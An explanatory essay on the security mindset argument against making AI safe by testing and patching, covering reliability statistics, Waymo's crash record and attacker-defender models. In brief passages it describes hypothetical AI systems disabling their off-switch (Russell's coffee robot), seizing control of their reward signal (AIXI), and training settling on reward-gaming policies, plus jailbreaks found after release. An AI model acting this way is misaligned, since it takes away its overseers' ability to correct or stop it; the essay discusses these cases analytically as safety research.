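# Can AI be made safe by testing and patching? The security mindset argument and the replies to it

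## What is the security mindset argument?

The security mindset argument is an objection to test-and-patch, the method of making a system safe by testing it, fixing each failure the tests find, and testing again. Developers start this process before release and continue it afterwards, when they also draw on incident reports and users' complaints. The argument, which AI safety researchers adopted from computer security, holds that test-and-patch fails when something searches for a system's faults, because the search reaches cases that the tests missed.

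Here, a fault is a defect in the system, and a failure is the bad behaviour that occurs when an input or situation triggers the fault. A program can have a fault for years without it causing a failure. A patch is a change developers make to remove one failure they have observed.

In AI, the loop applies to systems whose behaviour nobody wrote out line by line. Engineers train these systems with an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large number of internal values, a little at a time, so that the output scores better on some measure, called the objective. In one common form of training, the system tries out actions and receives a number, called the reward, for each result, and the procedure strengthens the behaviour that led to more reward. A language model is trained on large amounts of text, first to predict the next word and then to give answers that people rate well. An agent is an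 AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task.

Suppose testers find a question that gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. The developers might block the question with a filter, add a penalty to the objective, or train the model further on examples of refusals. Then they test again. Some of the testing is red-teaming, in which people or AI systems deliberately try to make a system fail so that its makers can fix it. After release, users keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a language model do what its safeguards should prevent.

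### The case for adding terms later

The best-known defence of patching in AI comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a short *Scientific American* article that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the public comments in which several prominent researchers then argued about this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person, its best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

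LeCun replied that designers would put safeguards into the objective from the start. He thought they would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave themselves no way of adding new terms to the objective once the machine misbehaved in a way nobody had foreseen.

He argued that people have long corrected bad objectives after the fact, by teaching children and by passing laws for adults and corporations. Machines should be easier to correct, he thought, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while a law only changes a person's incentives. He expected mistakes, like early jetliners losing wings and early cars lacking seat belts. His example was Facebook, which stopped maximizing clicks, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, after the company saw what those measures encouraged.

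Russell thought the same example supported his side. Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and it learned this from the results. The episode shows that companies patch objectives, but not that the replacement was right, and Russell assumed that the platform was still optimizing some fixed objective.

Ben Pace singled out LeCun's remark in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). He argued that someone who patches one flaw and then relaxes is betting that no powerful optimizer will look for similar flaws. The bet is sound for many systems, because when somebody triggers a bug by accident, the developers see it and fix it. But by the time the owners of an insecure government computer notice anything, an intruder is already inside and acting against them. Pace thought LeCun disagreed with the worriers mainly because LeCun believed that nobody can usefully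 discuss the safety of machines that nobody yet knows how to build, rather than because of this point about patching.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Security engineers had drawn Pace's distinction between accident and attack decades earlier. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) discusses cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages by which computers establish each other's identity. Researchers routinely found bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, even though such a protocol may consist of only two to five messages. The paper cites a 1995 attack on a protocol that Needham had published with a colleague in 1978.

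They attributed the trouble to a hostile opponent who can alter messages at will. The engineer is in effect programming a computer that gives the most damaging wrong answers at the worst moment, which they called Satan's computer. The more common kind is Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001) explained the difference in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*. A reliable program has to work despite random errors and mistakes, while a secure one has to work against an intelligent adversary who repeatedly tries to make it fail. He added that there was already a good deal of research on how to deal with Murphy's computer.

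The complaint about patching is even older. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer, served on "tiger teams" that had official permission to try to break into military computers, and in his experience they always found serious weaknesses within hours or days. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) wrote of a "penetrate and patch treadmill". The manufacturer Honeywell once fixed every implementation flaw his team had reported in the Multics operating system, but the team broke in again through a flaw that the fixes had introduced.

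Schell gave several reasons to expect this. Testing every possible program against a substantial computer would take longer than the sun will last. New teams tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and a real attacker would probably bring new people. The designer also has to find every hole, while the enemy needs only one. He worried most about a future computer that tiger teams had failed to penetrate, because people would then find it plausible that the machine was secure.

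"Penetrate and patch" became a stock phrase for the practice. Marcus Ranum, who invented the proxy firewall, described it in a piece for USENIX, the computing systems association, as "find a bug, fix a bug", over and over. He also ranked it third on his list of the dumbest ideas in his field, which Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* brought to a wider audience of programmers. Security professionals did not all agree with him. Ranum described the practice as the current trend, and Errata Security's *Why the "Penetrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) defended it as essential.

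### Schneier's essay and Yudkowsky's dialogue

The argument takes its name from *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008). Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while the security mindset means "thinking about how things can be made to fail". He recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to send in with an address so that the company could post some. His friend was surprised that one could get ants by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named. He thought similarly about SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His idea was to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.

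Readers immediately objected that good engineers also study failure. One of them, Pat Cahalan, drew a better distinction by saying that engineers mostly consider unintelligent failures, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security people consider failures that somebody has deliberately caused. He added that unintelligent failures are often orders of magnitude more likely, so in practice it can be wiser to listen to the engineer. Daemonology's *Security is Mathematics* disputed the essay's suggestion that the security mindset is rare and hard to teach, arguing that universities have long trained people in it.

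Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI, applied the idea to those risks in 2017. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* is a fictional conversation between a philanthropist and a security professional, and it contains the example that much of the later discussion is based on.

Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ (a 1 followed by 2,400 zeros). Suppose also that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program do something its designer never intended. That is more bad inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, but only one in 10²³⁰⁰ of all possible inputs.

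If the program had received a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, it would have received about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs. The chance that even one of them was bad would be about 4 in 10²²⁷⁴. Random inputs would therefore never trigger the fault, either in testing or in use.

Someone who understands the program can look for a check the programmer forgot and write an input to exploit it, rather than trying inputs at random. How much this shortens the search depends on the system, but Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a reference page on applying the security mindset to AI, gives an example in which we can calculate the reduction. A program guards a dangerous action with a 20-character password, and its builder has proved that it never accepts a wrong one. If each character is one of the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, there are about 4 × 10³⁹ possible passwords.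 But the program compares a guess with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first character takes very slightly longer to fail. An attacker who measures the delays can find the first character, then the next, and so on, with at most 95 × 20 = 1,900 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out network noise.

The numbers in Yudkowsky's kilobyte example are illustrative and don't describe a real program. If bad inputs are that rare, random trials and an informed search will lead to completely different conclusions about the same system.

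In the dialogue, the philanthropist concludes that the difficulty lies in facing an opponent who may be cleverer than the programmer. The security professional, who speaks for Yudkowsky, calls this almost right but says the optimization matters more than the adversary. By optimization he means any process that goes through many options and keeps those that score highest on some measure. Such a process selects for unusual states of the system and can reach states the designer never imagined. If the system has no way of misbehaving, the opponent's cleverness makes no difference. The focus on optimization matters a great deal for AI because it lets the argument apply even where nobody wishes the system harm.

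Yudkowsky also distinguished "ordinary paranoia", the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one, from the deeper skill of identifying the assumptions a system's safety rests on and removing as many as possible. For example, a computer that stores only a scrambled form of each password no longer depends on keeping the password file secret. He borrowed another example from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*. Companies used to send automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies and returned messages, some of which contained bank statements. An ordinary paranoid might have asked how likely it was that anyone would register the domain, while someone with the deeper skill would have noticed the assumption that replies go nowhere and made sure the system didn't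 depend on it. Yudkowsky still thought many shallow defences were good ideas, but he objected to relying on them as the main line of defence.

### The argument step by step

None of these writers set the argument out as a list of premises, but one can assemble it from them:

1. Tests sample cases. Nobody can try every input and situation, so a passed test speaks directly only for the cases that someone tried.
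2. Some dangerous faults are too rare among the possible cases to show up in the sample.
3. Something searches for those faults, or for results that it can reach only through them.
4. A patch removes the observed instance and leaves the cause, so that related failures remain for the search to find.

If all four hold, developers can test and patch the system many times, finding fewer failures each time, and it will still fail when the search reaches a case that nobody tested.

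The premise that tests cover only a sample of cases is almost a matter of arithmetic. A tester can check every case in some very small systems, but no one will do that for a language model. The other three premises are empirical, and they hold for some systems but not others. A system may have no dangerous faults left, or only common ones that turn up in the first week of testing. There may also be no search for odd states, as with a garden sprinkler, because nobody would gain anything by finding them.

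Only some patches leave the cause of a problem in place. A programmer who adds a missing length check may have removed the fault for good, but a filter that blocks one phrase leaves the underlying model unchanged. A commenter under Pace's post raised the possibility that "hacks are enough", meaning that people might be fine if they apply a quick fix to every problem they notice. The same commenter disliked the suggestion because nobody had said what counts as a quick fix. The lack of a definition is also a problem for the security mindset argument, since its fourth premise becomes true by definition if someone calls every successful repair "principled" and every failed one "a patch".

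If nothing searches for the system's faults, the system is like Murphy's computer, where rare faults cause rare failures and it makes sense to test in proportion to use. If patches remove the causes of failures, each round of testing and patching leaves fewer faults than the last, and the loop may end. The second premise also assumes that tests are only samples. Red-teaming is itself a search for faults, and when developers do it well, the question becomes whether their search gets further than the one the system will face after release.

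Arbital states more formally why security is harder than most engineering. A bridge builder's problem has the form "there exists a design that works", while a security engineer's has the form "there exists a design such that, for all attacks within the opponents' reach, it holds". Past attacks that failed are evidence for the "for all" part, but they cannot prove it. The comparison makes bridge building look slightly too easy, since a bridge also has to stand in all weathers, but weather does not search for weak points as an attacker does.

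### Three possible searchers

In computer security, the one searching for flaws is a person, and people search for flaws in AI systems too. Some write jailbreaks for fun or reputation, and others want help with a crime. They learn from one another and try to work around new patches.

Training is also a search. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Pace quotes, described modern machine learning as a process that tries out huge numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, then refines and finally deploys the ones that do well on the training objective. If a fault in the objective lets a policy score well without doing what the designers wanted, training can settle on that policy even if no one intended it. Facebook's clicks are a mild example, since a recommendation system scored on clicks will come to favour clickbait if that is what people click on.

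A deployed agent may also find faults while looking for a way to do its task, because the shortest route may go through one. Arbital gives the theoretical example of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined people controlling the signal to teach the agent what to do. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. This would not be a malfunction, because AIXI is defined to maximize reward.

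Arbital concedes that the comparison with security is imperfect, since an AI system that turns out as intended is not an adversary, and commenters there dispute whether training resembles an attacker. Developers can't control the aims of people who write jailbreaks, but they do choose the training objective and the task they give an agent, so changing the objective can redirect the search itself as well as block one of its results. LeCun's proposal to add new terms to the objective is therefore strongest against training and agents. It does much less against human attackers, since a new term may make the model harder to misuse but doesn't make attackers any less motivated.

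### The separate claim about irreversible failure

People who make the argument often add that the first serious failure of a very capable AI system could be one nobody recovers from, leaving no chance to patch the system and test it again. Pace's intruder who is already inside the computer suggests this concern, as does a summary of the 2019 debate by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing a misaligned objective, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential.

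The two claims are independent. NASA's software for space probes faces no opponent, but engineers get only one attempt at a mission. According to Arbital, they would therefore fix even a bug that crashes the probe only when seven planets line up. By contrast, people constantly try to game Google's search rankings, as Pace notes, and have done so for decades, but Google can correct a manipulated result the next day.

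Someone who thinks every AI failure will be recoverable may thus still have to accept that patching will never finish, and weigh the harm that failures do along the way. The fear of an unrecoverable failure is a reason to distrust test-and-patch even if nothing searches for faults, because after release developers learn from failures, which people must survive for the method to work. In the debate, LeCun rejected the claim about irreversibility outright, arguing that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Even if he is right, his reply does not affect the four premises.

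## What can passed tests show about a system's safety?

Passed tests can provide some evidence of safety even though they only sample the cases, which is the argument's first premise. A pollster can estimate how millions of people will vote by asking a random sample of a thousand. Reliability engineers treat software in much the same way. They draw their tests at random from the system's operational profile, the distribution of inputs and situations it meets in use. If a third of the questions people ask a chatbot are about cooking, about a third of the test questions should be too.

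### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fixed share p of the inputs in its operational profile. One random test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If n independent tests drawn from the operational profile all pass, the failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would have given n straight passes a chance of less than 5%. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

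If a system passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A system that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular system is safe.

The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, so three thousand clean tests give the same bound for a program with a million possible inputs as for Yudkowsky's one-kilobyte program with 10²⁴⁰⁰. The fact that untested cases vastly outnumber tested ones is therefore not, by itself, an objection to testing. The security mindset argument has to show that the tested inputs do not represent those the system will later receive.

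The bound is fairly loose, though. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could fail a thousand times a day and still be within 0.1%. Testers need three million clean tests to show a failure rate below one in a million. If a single test out of n fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The tests also have to be independent, because testers learn little more from 3,000 versions of nearly the same question than from one. Graders have to recognise failures too. If they overlook half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

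### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Some systems need much lower failure rates than this. In the early 1990s, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked whether anyone could demonstrate such rates. They later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they were prompted by a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 340 years.

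In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA did a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years. Engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of its failure rate.

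Running the tests faster than real time helps in some cases. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would in theory be enough. But a flight control computer processes ten or more inputs every second, so faster testing would save very little time.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered mathematical models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They thought combining these with test results would raise the level of reliability one could demonstrate, but not enough to demonstrate ultra-high reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising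 that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

These limits hold even if nobody is attacking the system. They are limits on what testers can show, and a program may well be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. They hardly matter for a system that can tolerate one failure in ten thousand uses, since many developers can complete 30,000 tests without a failure, but they matter a great deal when the failure must never happen.

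### Reliability growth

The rule of three applies to a program that stays the same. A developer who fixes each failure is testing a series of programs, so strictly speaking the count of clean tests goes back to zero after every fix. Reliability growth models avoid starting again by using the whole history of failures and fixes. If the gaps between failures get longer as the fixes accumulate, the models extrapolate that trend to estimate the failure rate of the latest version.

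The gains from fixing bugs can be very large at first. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who removed bugs one at a time from several programs and measured the failure rate at each stage. The first program failed on 98% of its inputs after one bug was removed, 0.26% after three, and 0.077% after six. The second and third fixes together cut the failure rate by a factor of almost 380, while the next three together cut it by a factor of about 3.4.

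Butler and Finelli then asked how long the same process would take to reach their one-in-a-billion target, generously assuming that the trend would continue. The developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Fixes have diminishing returns because random tests tend to find faults in the order users would have run into them. Suppose a program has ten common faults, each causing a failure on one input in a thousand, and a thousand rare faults, each causing a failure on one input in ten million. If no input triggers two faults, the program fails on about 1% of its inputs, almost always because of a common fault.

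The developers run 10,000 random tests and fix every fault that shows up, without introducing new ones. Each common fault has less than a one in 20,000 chance of going undetected, so they will almost certainly find all ten. They can expect to find about one of the thousand rare faults. The failure rate drops from about 1% to about 0.01%. The developers have prevented 99% of the failures, although about 99% of the faults are still there.

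This is an excellent result for users. The rule of three also holds for the repaired program. If another 10,000 tests all passed, testers would put its failure rate below 0.03%, and the true rate is about 0.01%. The estimate is correct despite the 999 remaining faults because users will so rarely encounter any of them.

Real software has a similar pattern. *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (Edward Adams, 1984) studied the service history of several IBM products. It modelled each fault as causing problems at random, at its own rate. Many of the faults would each have surfaced only once in thousands of years of use. Most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which users found early in a product's life.

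Adams thought that once code had been in use for some hundreds of months, the typical customer would do better to leave most newly found faults alone until they caused a problem. Preparing and installing a fix takes effort, and the fix can introduce a new fault, as Honeywell's repairs to Multics did. Adams's advice makes sense for accidental failures, because a fault that has never troubled a customer will probably not do so next year either.

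A product with many users can accumulate thousands of years of running time quickly. If 10,000 customers run a program continuously, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running time will appear about twice a year. This is one reason developers keep collecting incident reports after release, when users together run far more cases than any test laboratory could.

### The record of self-driving cars

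Few AI products have a failure rate that outsiders can compare with a baseline. Self-driving cars do, because companies in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and human drivers use the same streets. Alphabet's Waymo also publishes its mileage. It tests its software before release and updates the whole fleet when the cars make mistakes on the road.

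Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They include crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
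| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

There were about three serious crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 58. There were also 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists than in the benchmark.

To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most. They also raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, which helps Waymo a little, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be roughly 74% lower. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed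 version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles.

The figures are the company's own, so an independent check is useful. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, published *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only those crashes in the federal reports that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

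The result varied between cities. The IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they counted different kinds of crash over different periods. IIHS president David Harkey warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

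Critics also object to the benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the complaint that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on the roads as they are now. That is reasonable, and pedestrians benefit whether the improvement comes from the software or the sensors. But with this benchmark, no one can tell from the crash rates how much of the improvement came from testing and patching.

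Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a different point in the same article. He said that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. Waymo's trouble with school buses supports him to some extent. Drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and Austin's school district documented 19 occasions when Waymo's cars failed to do so properly. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

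Waymo said that a software fix had reached all the affected vehicles by November 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after that date, and a year later it opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, so a fleet can have a very good crash record and still repeat the same dangerous mistake.

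Fatal crashes are harder to assess because they are so rare. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse them separately. Even if the cars had driven all 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would only put the fatal crash rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

The record is also evidence only about driving on city streets. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in which robotaxis entered active construction zones. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall while it worked on a remedy. Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety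 Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would behave in a closed freeway lane, because the operational profile those miles sampled did not include any.

### What the method assumes about the inputs

The freeway incidents happened because the cars went somewhere new. Engineers can in principle deal with that by testing in the new conditions before they rely on the old figures. The rule of three and the growth models also assume that where the inputs fall does not depend on where the faults are.

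The assumption is quite reasonable for ordinary driving. Road crews close a lane because the surface needs repair, whether or not a robotaxi can handle the closure. Most people who use a chatbot ask about whatever they want to know, without knowing which questions it handles badly. If their questions happen to cluster around a fault, random tests drawn from the same profile will too, so the testers will find it early.

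The estimate fails if inputs become more likely to trigger the faults remaining after testing, as happens when someone or something searches for those faults. The hypothetical program with 999 rare faults fails on one input in 10,000 only while people use it as they did when the developers sampled their test inputs.

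## How does a search for faults change what passed tests show?

A search for faults can turn a rare failure into the usual result without adding any faults to the system. For example, a program that reads suppliers' offers for a factory might misplace the decimal point in one offer out of 10,000 and read the price as far too low. If its developers test it on 3,000 random offers, the chance that it reads them all correctly is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. If it does, the developers could use the rule of three to put its error rate below 0.1%, and they would be right, since the true rate is 0.01%.

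At first the staff show the program one offer at a time and ask whether to accept it. It makes a mistake about once in 10,000 decisions. Then the factory asks it to read 10,000 offers for each purchase and accept the cheapest. If a misread price always looks lower than any genuine one, a single misreading among the 10,000 makes the program accept the misread offer.

Suppose a share e of the options is faulty, and the program picks the best of n independent options. As with n random tests, the chance that all n are sound is (1 − e)ⁿ. If a faulty option always wins when there is one, the program picks a faulty option with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1/10,000, this gives:

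| Offers compared per purchase | Chance of a wrong purchase |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The search leads to far more mistakes than the same number of decisions about single offers would. If the staff made 10,000 decisions about single offers, there would also be a 63% chance of at least one mistake, but they could expect only one in total. With the search, they can expect about 6,300 of 10,000 purchases to be wrong. The program misreads offers at the same rate as before, but it now reads 100 million of them to make those purchases and discards nearly all the ones it read correctly.

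The developers' tests were accurate about single offers, but the factory needs to know how often whole purchases go wrong. If the developers had tested whole purchases, with 10,000 offers to choose from in each, the program would have passed three in a row only about 5% of the time. The rule of three is therefore reliable again if testers run the same search as users, but it makes the program look safer than it is if they run a weaker one. Developers who tested choices among 100 offers would see a failure rate of 1%, and they could work out the 63% rate for choices among 10,000 only if they knew that misread offers always win.

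### Selection without an opponent

Nobody in the factory example wants the program to fail. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician then at MIRI, stressed in *Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) that any optimization, hostile or not, drastically changes small probabilities.

His example uses numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that one such number exceeds 4 is about 0.003%. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, the chance that it is more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) But if someone draws 100,000 numbers, the chance that the largest exceeds 4 is about 96%, and with a million numbers, the largest is practically certain to exceed 4.

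Garrabrant's other example is more awkward for testers, because a weak search gives no hint of what a strong one will do. The search draws random numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the one it keeps is about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes almost no difference. With a million numbers, about 2,000 will be above 0.998, and each of those is further from 0.499 than zero is. The number kept is therefore almost certain to be close to 1, whereas with 0.501 it is almost certain to be close to 0. Someone who compared 0.499 and 0.501 using ten numbers would reasonably conclude that the choice didn't matter.

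Garrabrant inferred that strong optimization calls for precision closer to a mathematician's, because the difference between 99.99% and 100% begins to matter. He wanted people to understand AI systems as thoroughly as they understand steam engines, but he was not asking for certainty that a system is safe.

### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

Defenders can try to find faults before attackers do. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) calculates how hard this is. In its example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer that runs a large product such as Windows 2000, and Brian has to stop him. Anderson assumes that the product has a million bugs, each of which surfaces on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy has a day job and can manage 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens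 of PhDs and help from allied governments, so he can manage ten million hours a year.

Paddy's 1,000 hours of testing give each bug a one in a million chance of surfacing, so he can expect to find about one. Brian's ten million hours raise that chance to about 1%, so he can expect to find about 10,000 bugs, and the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is also only about 1%. Anderson gives the figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian would need a hundred million hours a year to reach them. He would need about 690 million hours to have an even chance of finding Paddy's bug.

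Paddy has the advantage in this example even though he and Brian both test at random, because Paddy can use any of the million bugs, while Brian has to find the particular one that Paddy has found. As Anderson pointed out in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, such a system fails about once every 1,000 hours, which is easy to measure. Brian's tests can therefore show him how unreliable the system is, but removing 10,000 bugs only lengthens the interval between failures to about 1,010 hours.

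Anderson considered three things that might reduce Paddy's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, in which case Paddy needs about a hundred helpers to find one as quickly. Perhaps half the dangerous bugs have a common cause and a new compiler can remove them all at once, although by the same arithmetic this only doubles the time Paddy needs. Or the designers could make the security-critical part small enough for someone to find all its bugs, which would help Brian most. If that part had only ten bugs, Paddy would need about 100,000 years to find one.

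The example also puts Brian at a disadvantage by assuming that all the bugs are equally hard to find. If some surface much more often than others, both sides will tend to find those first, and Brian is more likely to have already found Paddy's bug. Bugs vary in this way in the reliability growth model that Anderson used in the later chapter, and doubling the testing time roughly halves the failure rate. Real software may be less favourable to the defence. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Rescorla, 2004) reported that vulnerability discovery in Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the two products with long records, declined much more slowly than in earlier research. Testers also look in different places. Anderson noted that software often seems very reliable after one person has tested it at length, but another person then finds several new bugs as soon as they try it.

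*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a bound on how long a weakness can survive repeated rounds of automated tests, red-teaming and incident reports. If defenders have at least a chance q of resolving it in each round, it survives n rounds with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. With at least a 1% chance per round, the probability that it survives 300 rounds is at most about 5%. But if the defenders' chance starts at 10% and halves every round, because they lose interest or the weakness is hard to reach, the weakness has about an 81% chance of surviving no matter how long testing continues.

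AI tools could speed up both sides, and in Anderson's example the size of the speedup determines which side benefits. If Paddy and Brian each work ten times as fast, Paddy finds about ten bugs in a year, and Brian has missed nine of them. At a hundred times the speed, Paddy finds about 100, and Brian has missed 37. At a thousand times, Brian has found all but about 45 of the original million, and Paddy has only about a 4% chance of finding one that Brian has missed. Smaller speedups help the attacker, but a large enough one helps the defender because he runs out of bugs to find, provided that he can fix them all and the fixes add no new ones.

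Either condition may fail. Anderson joked that Microsoft would have stopped reading Brian's flood of reports. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which models the cost of finding bugs with language models, counts the work as finished only when a maintainer has something to act on. Finding bugs more cheaply therefore helps only as far as people can check the reports. The model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) does not assume a fixed stock of bugs that could run out. In its baseline case, attacks grow at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover them at 0.25 and patch them at 0.20, and the expected total is 34 exploits. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises the attackers' net growth to 0.55 but discovery only to 0.50, and the expected total becomes infinite. The numbers are hypothetical, but in this model equal improvements to both sides can shift the balance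 toward attackers.

Defenders may not need to find every bug, either. According to *The worst truism in information security*, they win when an attack costs more than it is worth. A sandbox, which keeps a program from touching the rest of the computer, may force an attacker to combine several bugs instead of using one.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models layers of defence with the same formula as the purchasing program, with attackers in place of offers. Suppose an attacker needs ten tries to break each layer, and each of the nine failed tries has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker. With three layers, a single attacker gets through unnoticed about 6% of the time, so at least one of 100 attackers almost certainly will. With ten layers, the chance that any of 1,000 attackers gets through unnoticed is only about 7%. Each attacker's chance shrinks exponentially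 with the number of layers, so a few more layers can offset a great many more attackers. This holds only if each layer needs its own attack, since ten layers that one trick can open protect no better than one.

### How much better faulty options must score

The 63% in the factory example depends on misread offers always looking cheapest. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when bad options have only a slight advantage. They imagined an AI system choosing a strategy, such as a way of pricing insurance. A few strategies are unethical, meaning that they would bring fines or boycotts if people found out. The system doesn't account for that cost, so it overestimates how profitable these strategies are.

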